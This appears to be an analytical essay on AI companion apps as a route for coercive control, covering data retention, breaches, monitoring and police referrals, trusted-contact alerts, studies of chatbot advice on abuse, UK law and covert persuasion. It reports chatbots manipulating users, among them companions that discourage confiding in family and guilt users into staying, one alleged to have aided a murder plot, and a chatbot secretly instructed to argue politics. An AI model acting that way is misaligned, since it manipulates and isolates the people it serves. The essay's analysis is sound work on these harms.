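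ChatGPT is a general assistant, but a court could make a similar order against the deployer of a companion. Survivor groups quickly objected to the OpenAI order. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence warned of "exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court" in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025). Belle Torek, a lawyer and technology safety specialist there, made the argument more fully in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* (2025). US victim services that take federal money may not share a survivor's identifying details without her written consent, and a lawyer owes her confidentiality. A mass-market chatbot usually isn't covered by either rule. A survivor might ask it "Can my abuser see my phone records?" and then delete the question, without knowing that the company has kept it.

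Torek adds that lawyers often use digital evidence to attack a person's credibility or fitness, which matters in disputes over children. An abuser who could never unlock his partner's phone might therefore try to get her chats through a family court. Neither Torek nor NNEDV describes a case of this happening. Their warning rests on practitioners' judgement, though it follows naturally from how litigation works.

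OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025. In a statement that October, OpenAI (2025) said that it still held some user data from April to September 2025, that only a small, audited legal and security team could see it, and that the company was resisting the publishers' demands. Data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK was exempt, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

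*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026. By then OpenAI had handed over a sample of 20 million chat logs, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). The publishers complained that the sample was too heavily redacted to use. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and asked the judge to punish it, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. Survivor groups fear instead that OpenAI has kept too much.

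OpenAI fought the order, but its intentions made little difference to a user who had pressed "delete". Even a sincere deletion policy therefore gives limited protection once the text has reached the company's servers.

### Breaches and advertising

Hackers can also steal chats. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site offering AI girlfriends, including about 1.9 million email addresses and prompts in which users had described their fantasies. After a breach like this, users can't rely on being anonymous among millions, because anyone who obtains the data, including a suspicious partner, can search it for an email address they know.

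Age checks can make a breach worse. Character AI and Jupi AI offer age verification through outside firms that use a photo or facial scan along with identity documents. Brigham and colleagues point out that such systems have leaked data before. A leak that linked a passport to an account would make it much harder for the user to deny that the chats were hers.

A breach can also lead to the sale of users' data. Phillips, who has studied consumer DNA testing, notes that a data breach at 23andMe contributed to the financial trouble that led to its bankruptcy. Customers who had already lost control of their data then had to wonder who would buy it.

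Advertising is the least well-documented route. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the bankruptcy court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit Character AI's chats, but that warning is about what a buyer might do. Brigham and colleagues found that eight of their 30 apps asked permission to track the user's activity across other apps and websites, and that the device identifier was the type of data apps most often shared. Advertisers can learn a good deal from such data, including that someone uses an AI girlfriend app, but these findings don't show that any company has passed on the conversations themselves.

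A deployer can profit from what a companion has learned about a user without passing it on. It could use that information to choose what to advertise and when, and have the companion deliver the advertisement. EVA AI Girlfriend's subscription advertisements are already written in the companion's voice, though Brigham and colleagues did not report that the advertisements drew on private chats.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which runs the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025 for failings that included processing personal data without a proper legal basis and having no working age checks. Brigham and colleagues note that dating and sex-toy apps, which hold similarly intimate data, have paid substantial fines for sharing it with third parties.

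### A state or a hostile operator

The deployers discussed so far are businesses that want customers, but a deployer might instead want influence. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, an essay on foreign influence, argues that a state could do more with a companion than with social media. Propaganda on social media is public, so journalists and researchers can find and answer it. A companion talks to one person in private, often about painful things, and mixes its political remarks with comfort. Someone whose companion helped them through a divorce may refuse to believe that it works for a foreign government. The operation could also be cheap, because a companion app can run on an existing commercial model.

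The essay's two hypothetical examples are a Russian companion that offers mental health support while presenting the war in Ukraine as self-defence, and a Chinese one that introduces "diverse" views on Taiwan. The essay also claims that American, European and Chinese models explain US support for Israel in different ways. Even if they do, the differences could come from the models' training data and don't show that anyone set out to steer users. There appears to be no documented case of a state running an AI companion for influence.

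Any deployer can write political instructions for its characters. Attracting and keeping users would be harder, but the bankruptcy of Character AI suggests that an operator could instead buy a companion people already love, along with the record of what they have told it. There is no sign that Octave plans to do this. But Octave's identity became public only because a judge insisted on it, and many company sales involve no judge.

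### The companies' safeguards

Deployers dispute that they are the danger. In 2025 Character AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It called this one of several "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its peers' measures. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company announced more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. The company can send parents weekly statistics about a child's activity without revealing the chats. It also says the new owner will maintain its standards of safety and privacy.

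Other companies point to similar measures. Seven of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined have terms that direct people in a mental health crisis to services such as a hotline. Jupi AI describes filters that detect and block messages about suicide. Replika promises not to use conversations for advertising, and OpenAI can point to its resistance in court and its limits on staff access.

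Some of these measures may do good. Keeping children out of open-ended chats is a costly step for a company with many teenage users, and a hotline number costs nothing to include and could save someone's life. But most of the measures protect users from harmful conversations or from other people, and do little to restrain the company. Marta can't check whether staff have read her chats or whether the latest update gave her companion new instructions, and a company short of money could break its promise about advertising. The evidence for these safeguards is also mostly the companies' own descriptions, which are weaker evidence than even a measured technical effect.

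Some safeguards also increase the company's power. A company has to examine what its users write to spot those who are suicidal, so closer monitoring for suicide risk lets it learn more about everyone else.

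## The view that monitoring can protect users

Scanning everyone's chats is intrusive, but some conversations ought to reach another person. If a woman told a friend that she planned to kill herself or her ex-husband, the friend would probably tell somebody, even after promising not to. People confide such plans to chatbots too, and then only the company running the chatbot can act.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a teenager's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed it and closed it but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself, as The Logic reported. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention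 the target, method and timing. It would now report the same account.

A case in Florida shows how monitoring can protect a user's former partner. In March 2026 a 21-year-old woman ended a relationship by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. She later described the man to police as volatile, jealous and controlling. He told ChatGPT about the breakup and soon described how he would kill her. He also told it that she didn't know about these threats, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). OpenAI's system flagged the chats, and after a human review the company reported him to the FBI. Local police checked that she was safe and compared his chats with the harassing messages she had saved. They arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and was sentenced to eight years' probation, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

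Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, and one case can't show how often such reports make people safer. But the woman knew only about the harassment, not the plan, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI should have kept quiet.

Far more users are a danger to themselves. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. If roughly a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT each week, as the company claims, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, some of them children. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods. The company launched parental controls the next month, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025)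 describes.

### What parents, friends and the police see

A company can alert someone without showing them the conversation:

| Recipient | What prompts the message | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|
| Parent linked to a teenager's ChatGPT account | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or OpenAI closes the account over conversations about violence | The type of concern, any account closure and sources of help, but no chats |
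| Trusted contact of an adult ChatGPT user | Reviewers find a serious concern about suicide | A note that suicide came up in a worrying way, but no chats |
| Parent of a Character AI user | A weekly report | Activity statistics, but no chats |
| Police in the Florida case | Reviewers found threats to kill | Two months of the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies |

OpenAI's reviewers see more than the parent or friend, since they have to read a flagged conversation to judge it.

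According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off voice mode or stop ChatGPT from using saved memories. The teenager has to accept the link between their accounts and can end it at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if they do. A teenager can link to only one parent, and the controls end when the teenager turns 18 and the account becomes an adult account.

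OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary version for adults, available since May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the chat, usually aiming to finish within an hour. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and asks the contact to reach out.

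The rules for reports to the police are much less clear. OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many were about partners or how many were mistakes. Anthropic makes such reports too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two reports by Anthropic in six weeks and complains that the company has published no threshold for either.

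US law lets companies disclose chats voluntarily in an emergency but, as Huxiu notes, doesn't set a specific safety standard. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, argues for requiring companies to report serious threats. It concedes that a police visit can startle someone and lead to serious harm, and it proposes that experts screen the reports first. The man in Florida presumably wrote so freely because he thought nobody would read his chats. Publicity about monitoring may make others like him more guarded, along with suicidal users who only want to talk.

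### Protecting a user's partner

Most of these alerts protect the user. *Responsible AI for AI companions must actively combat violence toward intimate partners*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that companies should also protect the user's partner, who may never open the app.

Suppose Paul has a companion of his own. Every evening he tells it how Marta has disrespected him and rehearses what he will say and do to her, and it keeps agreeing with him. A safety test of whether the companion is good for Paul might find nothing wrong. According to the paper, companions are especially risky here because they combine a lasting, humanlike relationship with constant validation, so a user can rehearse violence unchallenged.

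The paper proposes that survivors of partner violence help test companions and design the benchmarks for them. It also proposes that companies monitor users' behaviour and respond with graduated enforcement, presumably starting with something like a warning and ending with a ban. Finally, it calls for researchers to develop finer categories of harm for identifying a pattern of violence across long conversations.

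The last proposal addresses a weakness in filters that check each message separately. "She should have asked me first" is an ordinary complaint, but it suggests coercive control when it follows three months of messages about her clothes, her phone and her friends. However, a company can find such a pattern only if it keeps and analyses months of chats, which would also expose people who have good reason to want theirs deleted.

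Before a company built this, I would want to know whether rehearsing abuse with an AI companion makes a man more likely to commit it, or whether some men calm down after venting.

The company would also need a way to tell an abuser from a victim when it has only one person's account. An abused woman may write about violence constantly, and sometimes about wanting revenge. If the system mistook her for an abuser, she could lose her AI companion.

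A monitoring system could also make the opposite mistake and treat a false claim of abuse as true. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan his murder. If the allegations are true, someone should have been monitoring that conversation, but a system that took her word for the abuse would have protected her instead of her husband.

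Bans are also easy to get around. OpenAI discovered after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the killer had used a second account.

### Parental control apps

Parents have been able to buy monitoring software for years, and some of it is hard to distinguish from stalkerware. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 Android apps from Google's Play Store with 20 "sideloaded" apps, which parents download from outside the official stores. To find the sideloaded apps, the researchers searched the web for 15 phrases a parent might use. They found 44 apps that weren't in the Play Store and kept the 20 with the most popular websites. Between May and November 2024, they tried out the apps, examined their code and privacy policies, and captured what data they could as the apps sent it.

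Of the 20 sideloaded apps, 17 disguised their names, often as part of the phone's system. None of the Play Store apps did, and Google's rules forbid it. Seventeen of the Play Store apps had safeguards such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was active. The sideloaded apps largely lacked these safeguards.

The sideloaded apps also protected children's data poorly. Two sent sensitive data as plain text, and a third used a nonstandard encryption scheme that other researchers had shown how to break. Ten had no privacy policy that covered the app. Separately, a breach at one vendor in May 2024 exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses. A parent who installs such an app to protect a child may expose the child's messages to strangers.

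Eight of the 20 sideloaded apps matched a list of technical signs of stalkerware that women's shelters use. A second, broader list flagged 16. Neither list reliably separates stalkerware from dual-use apps, and the first also flagged Life360, a family location app with over 100 million downloads. A match therefore doesn't prove that a vendor intends its app for abuse. The marketing is better evidence of intent, since 12 sideloaded apps advertised monitoring of dating apps such as Tinder, which are for adults. Five also had no features specific to parenting, such as time limits.

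The Play Store apps did contain more trackers (code that collects data for purposes such as analytics), with an average of 4.2 against 1.8 in the sideloaded apps. The study measured only what the apps did, so it can't show whether either kind made children safer. But it does show that a parent can supervise a child without a disguised app, and that a vendor's claim to protect children doesn't reliably indicate what it sells.

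Every sideloaded app used an Android permission that let it view the screen, presumably including any companion chat. OpenAI can keep transcripts out of its own alerts, but that won't help a teenager whose parent has installed one of these apps.

### Can AI recognise abuse?

An alert is useful only if the system can identify the right conversations. Three studies are relevant, although they tested the advice AI gives rather than the accuracy of alerts.

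*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on 193 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. The systems were two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abused people, Ruth and Aimee. Experts rated 268 answers to sincere questions and found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect, though the paper's introduction gives 81%. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%.

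Much of the bad advice would have been reasonable if the attacker had been a stranger. The systems recommended securing the home WiFi 19 times when the abuser lived in the home or the problem was spyware. In 80 answers, they failed to warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate. Two of the systems, Ruth and Aimee, also answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers, though the sample appears to have been very small.

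The researchers then asked 114 survivors to rate answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, and they rated the answers that experts considered perfect no differently from the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that survivors can't easily tell when advice is dangerous. Survivors mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments.

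GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old models. They also had an advantage that a monitoring system wouldn't have, because the prompt identified the user as a victim of abuse and put her safety first.

The second study used somewhat newer models and compared them with other sources of help. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, extracted 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They searched Google for every question and examined the replies on Reddit. In September 2025 they asked 50 of the questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the support chatbots Ruth and HopeChat.

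The researchers checked a sample for "damaging guidance", meaning advice that could increase the danger, destroy evidence or alert the abuser. They found it in 19.6% of the 250 chatbot answers, 17.3% of 236 relevant webpages and 13.3% of 30 relevant Reddit threads. These figures don't show that Reddit is safest, because only four threads contained damaging guidance, and the researchers left out irrelevant pages and threads but counted every chatbot answer. The figures do suggest that chatbots are not obviously worse than a web search, which many people would otherwise use.

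Some of the errors were failures to recognise abuse. When asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition. HopeChat turned away questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence.

The most recent evidence is more encouraging, at least for some models. *Same violence, different answer*, published in August 2026, tested how seven models respond to the woman who wants help writing a letter to apologise for refusing to share her location. The researchers prepared eight versions of her request, varying her partner's excuse and how upset he was. They sent each version to every model seven times in each of nine languages, which produced 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models wrote it in 30% of replies in English, 64% in Hindi and 80%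 in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 84% of the time in English and 2% of the time in Chinese.

Two-thirds of the letters the models wrote came in replies that called the partner's behaviour control or something similar, so a model can identify coercive control and still help with it. The five models refused more often when the partner said he wanted to keep her safe (67% of the time) than when he said an ex had cheated on him or simply that he loved her (45% in each case).

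This was one scripted request with fairly plain signs of control. A monitoring system would have to find rare cases among a huge number of ordinary arguments, and even a good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk of suicide, which matches OpenAI's 0.15%. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people at risk and about 1,000 who were not. Human reviewers could catch many of these errors, but only by reading the private chats of the roughly 1,000 people wrongly flagged. None of the three studies measured these error rates for abuse.

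### When the abuser gets the alert

Even a correct alert can do harm if it goes to the wrong person. Suppose Marta's companion had a trusted contact feature like ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* suggests choosing a family member or close friend, so she might have chosen Paul when things were better between them. Paul could also have added himself as the contact while signed in to her account.

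If Marta then wrote that she wanted to die because of how he treated her, the alert would go to him. It wouldn't quote her, but he would learn that she was confiding in the companion and could demand to see the conversation. He could also cite the alert in family court as evidence that she was unstable. ChatGPT's version of the feature allows only one contact, so she couldn't add her sister without removing him, and it would notify him if she did.

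A teenager can be in the same position. The parent who gets the alert may be the person the teenager is afraid of, and that parent will know something has changed if the teenager unlinks the accounts. Some abusers also watch a partner through a child's phone, yet none of the parental control apps that Maier and colleagues studied checked that both parents had agreed to the monitoring.

One reply is to share activity totals instead of content, as Character AI does with parents. Totals reveal less than transcripts. A parent can learn from them that a child spends four hours a day with a companion, but not that the child is suicidal, so sharing only totals removes most of the protection that justified monitoring.

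Another safeguard is to make monitoring visible, as most of the Play Store apps did. A teenager who sees a monitoring icon knows to be careful, and a partner can't easily pass off a visible app as part of the phone. But a man who demands his partner's password doesn't need to hide the monitoring, and an icon would only remind her that he is watching.

Letting the user choose the contact is the most promising reply, because it can keep a controlling partner out entirely. It fails when he makes the choice for her, or when she chose him before she saw the relationship as abusive. A companion could reduce both risks by letting her remove a contact without telling him, and by occasionally asking her, when she is alone in the app, whether she still trusts the contact. A friend who was silently removed might go on assuming that no alert meant no trouble. That risk seems worth taking, though nobody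 appears to have tested silent removal with abused people.

She could also choose someone outside her personal life, such as a support worker or a helpline. OpenAI's feature requires a named adult who accepts the role, so she could choose a support worker who agreed to it, but not a helpline.

OpenAI's published triggers for alerting parents and trusted contacts don't include a user's account of being abused, which may be wise. According to the World Health Organization's handbook for health workers, which *Same violence, different answer* uses as a standard, an abused woman's own wishes should determine the care she receives. On that principle, a companion that recognised abuse should tell her so, offer her help, and contact somebody else only if she asked it to. The Florida case was different because the threats came from the man who was planning the violence, and the report went to the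 police rather than to anyone he controlled.

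## The view that coercive control is the wrong comparison

People who reject the comparison with coercive control think an abusive partner can punish someone for refusing or leaving in ways a company can't, and that this difference matters more than any similarity. Someone under coercive control obeys because she fears what her partner will do if she refuses, and the abuse often continues after she leaves. He may wait outside her office, for example. If she deletes an AI companion, the company may email her to ask her to come back, but it can't hit her, take her children or turn up at her sister's house.

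Many people do stop using companions. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 of the 439 had quit. People who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to have stayed as everyone else, although the heaviest users were more likely to stay. The survey didn't measure how hard it was to quit, and most of the original participants didn't answer the follow-up.

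Sceptics also worry that applying the term "coercive control" to AI companions would weaken it. Sugiura and colleagues call the number of coercive control offences recorded in England and Wales "alarmingly low". Police officers and jurors already have to recognise a crime that may consist largely of rules about makeup and phone calls. If campaigners use the same term for an app that tells users it will miss them, officers and jurors may take the term less seriously. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if the sceptics are right, the broader usage would harm people who are being abused.

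McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) defend the comparison in *Invisible No More*, a report on chatbots and violence against women. As evidence of "chatbot-driven coercive control", they point to companions that shower new users with affection, discourage them from confiding in other people and make them feel guilty for leaving. One of their examples is ChatGPT telling a Californian teenager, whose parents sued OpenAI, that it was "honestly wise to avoid opening up to your mom" about his pain. They fear that young people who get used to such treatment from a chatbot will be slower to recognise it in a partner. That fear is reasonable but, like the sceptics' own, untested. Of the more than 2,300 studies they reviewed, only 12 dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls.

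### The offence in England and Wales

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section doesn't define "controlling" or "coercive". Prosecutors have to prove four things:

- The defendant behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards the victim, repeatedly or continuously.
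- The two were "personally connected" at the time.
- The behaviour had a serious effect. Either the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or she suffered serious alarm or distress that had a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities.
- The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would have a serious effect.

People are personally connected if they are relatives, if they are or have been married, engaged, in a civil partnership or in an intimate relationship, or if they have both been parents to the same child. Before 5 April 2023, ex-partners and relatives counted only if they lived with the victim. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 removed that condition, as Odysseos (2023) explains in *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*. Paul could therefore commit the offence after Marta has moved out. A survivor quoted in Surviving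 Economic Abuse's *Controlling or coercive behaviour legislation* called the change "a huge relief" because the abuse had seemed endless.

A company can't be married or related to Marta, and she has no intimate relationship with the company behind her companion. She might call the companion her boyfriend, but the character is not a legal person and can't be tried. No court seems to have considered the point, though the law's wording leaves little doubt.

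Prosecuting the company as an accessory, meaning someone who knowingly assists or encourages another person's crime, would also be difficult. As McGlynn and colleagues explain, when the chatbot itself behaves abusively, no user has committed a crime that the company could have assisted. Even if Paul had committed a crime, the company would have to know what it was helping him to do. McGlynn and colleagues describe applying current law to chatbots as "fitting square pegs into round holes", and propose a new offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. A court could then punish a company without treating it as an accessory.

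Paul fits the section much better. He is personally connected to Marta, and if he reads her chats for months, interrogates her about them and drives away the friends she mentions, his behaviour is plainly repeated. He might also use an AI of his own. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) warns that chatbots can supply scripts that present controlling behaviour as care. If Paul sends Marta such a message, the behaviour is still his, even if a chatbot wrote it.

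The serious effect may be the hardest element to prove. If Marta never learns that Paul reads her chats, the reading alone may cause her no fear or alarm, and prosecutors would have to rely on what he did with the information. Editing the companion could qualify even if she never found out, if prosecutors could show that the altered replies caused her serious distress. The offence is therefore least effective against the covert surveillance that a companion makes easy.

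Paul could argue that he was worried about her. He has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, but the defence does not cover behaviour that made her fear violence. The section also exempts people responsible for a child under 16, so it does not apply to a father who reads his 15-year-old daughter's companion chats, though it could cover a son who reads his elderly mother's.

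### Do companions help people?

Some evidence suggests that AI companions help their users, whereas calling them abusive suggests that users would be better off without them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos. In a further experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard seemed to matter more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

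A week is a short time in a relationship that may last years. Schoenberger quotes the marketing professor Hermann, who praises the work as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness", which seems about right. Human contact may also relieve loneliness more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

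Users who love their companions describe much larger benefits. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. An AI model classified 25.4% of the posts as reporting a clear net benefit and 3.0% as reporting a clear net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% and emotional dependency in 9.5%. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to her companion gave her energy to spend on her human friends. Another had read accounts on the forum of companions helping people escape abuse.

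These percentages can't show how often companions help. Most posts contained no clear verdict. The forum exists for people who value these relationships, and someone who quit in disgust would have little reason to post there. When a second AI model was used to sort the same posts, the two models' labels agreed only moderately. The forum is also a poor source of evidence about people like Marta, since 72.1% of posts came from writers who were single or mentioned no human partner. Far more of the posts were about ChatGPT than about dedicated companion apps.

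Longer studies are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues found that Character AI users who stayed heavily involved with chatbots reported lower well-being a year later. Spending less time with other people in person statistically explained most of the link. The associations were very small. The researchers adjusted for users' initial well-being, but a survey can't rule out that some users turned to chatbots because their social lives were already shrinking.

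*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 625 ChatGPT users, which is better evidence of cause. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who gave them up for one day, and met more people in person, but their mood didn't improve. Because 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, the experiment is weak evidence about companions.

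A companion can both help and harm the same person. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) compares having a companion with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. If Marta's companion comforts her but talks her out of visiting her sister, it may be better for her than no companion but much worse than a more responsibly designed one. The more it helps her, the more she will tell it, which also increases the risk to her privacy.

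### Four other ways to describe the company's power

Suppose the companion tells Marta that it will be lonely if she goes to her sister's tonight. Lawyers and legislators can object to that message without mentioning coercive control.

They can call it *manipulative design*, because it exploits her attachment to keep her in the app. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve US state laws it covers give minors extra protection, generally including measures against emotional manipulation. New York, one of the two exceptions, followed in October 2026 with a law restricting twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). The law's sponsor objected to chatbots that simulate sadness when a child puts them aside. These protections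 for minors do little for Marta, who is an adult.

*Consumer protection* treats the user as a customer who bought a faulty or misleading product. This approach suits broken privacy promises especially well and does not depend on a theory of relationships. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features instead of content and making privacy-respecting settings the default. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and prefers targeted safeguards for documented harms. Someone who rejects the comparison with coercive control could accept both positions.

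The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a *duty of loyalty* for companies that hold personal data, which would forbid them to use people's data or design products against those people's interests. Doctors and lawyers already owe something similar to the people who confide in them. The company would breach the duty of loyalty by keeping Marta at home to increase her screen time, even if it never lied to her. Lawmakers would have to specify who is owed the duty, since Paul pays for the account and Marta confides in the companion. If the company owed it to the subscriber, the duty could make things worse for Marta.

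Family law focuses on the relationship itself. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington accepts that an AI companion feels nothing, but argues that users' attachment is real and leaves them open to exploitation. In Huntington's view, ordinary product rules help but don't account for how attachment affects people. Family law already intervenes when unequal power makes a relationship harmful, and Huntington would apply the same approach to companies and their users. This view comes closest to the coercive control comparison, but it doesn't treat the company as an abuser.

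Loyalty is probably the best fit for the deployer, because it addresses the power the company gets from holding Marta's secrets and speaking to her through a companion she trusts. But none of the four would stop Paul from demanding her phone.

### What each party can do

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a threat model covers what a party can do, regardless of its intentions. A designer who left out the company because it isn't an abuser would miss one of the few parties that can change the companion without the user's password.

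The table sets out what each party could do, not how often anyone does it.

| Element | Partner | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Can read the chats with her phone or password, and compare them with what he sees at home | Can collect every chat on its servers, continuously | Can obtain chats through a breach, a sale or a court, often as a single copy |
| Isolation | Can drive away the friends she mentions | Can design a companion that competes with friends or discourages her from confiding in them | Can damage her relationships by exposing secrets |
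| Rule-setting | Can dictate her clothes, spending and movements | Can set rules inside the app | Usually can't, unless he blackmails her |
| Fear | Can threaten violence or the loss of her home or children | Can make her fear losing the companion or her privacy | Can make her fear exposure |
| Barriers to leaving | Can use money, children and threats, and continue the abuse after she goes | Can make her feel guilty, and keep records after she stops using the app | Has no relationship for her to leave, but can keep what he has copied |

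The comparison holds best for monitoring, where the deployer may well know more about Marta than Paul does. It holds partly for isolation. A companion could cut her off from her friends, but a deployer that only wants more of her time isn't trying to leave her without help, as Paul might be.

Deleting a companion app can be harder than the sceptics suggest. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who feel guilt and shame at abandoning a companion, including one who worried about it being left alone forever. On the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, someone who had lost access to a companion applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay to get it back. These people are attached, and some of them may be exploited. But losing something they value is different from being attacked for leaving, as a woman who leaves an abuser may be.

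The comparison to coercive control fails on fear and largely fails on rule-setting, because an ordinary deployer doesn't punish Marta for disobeying or govern how she lives outside the app. The deployer could still give Paul the means to do both by letting him read and edit everything from his own phone.

Motive also affects which defences will work. A company may drop a profitable feature if a regulator fines it enough, but fines may not deter Paul because he isn't after profit.

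The advice a product gives should differ too. Someone who is tired of a clingy app can delete it, ideally after saving anything she wants to keep, but deleting it could be dangerous for someone whose partner reads her chats.

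## Can a companion steer its user without being noticed?

A company's power over its users matters less if a companion can't change what they think or do. Experiments show that chatbots can draw out personal information and keep people talking for about a minute after they say goodbye. A chatbot that quietly argued about politics for eight weeks barely changed anyone's mind. No experiment seems to have tested whether a companion can cut someone off from friends and family, the effect that would most resemble coercive control.

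A user can miss steering in two ways. She may overlook the message, such as a remark the companion slips into a conversation about something else. Or she may read and answer the message without knowing that someone told the companion to send it.

### Changing opinions

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test of covert persuasion so far. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of popular assistants and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came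 up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would swing the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

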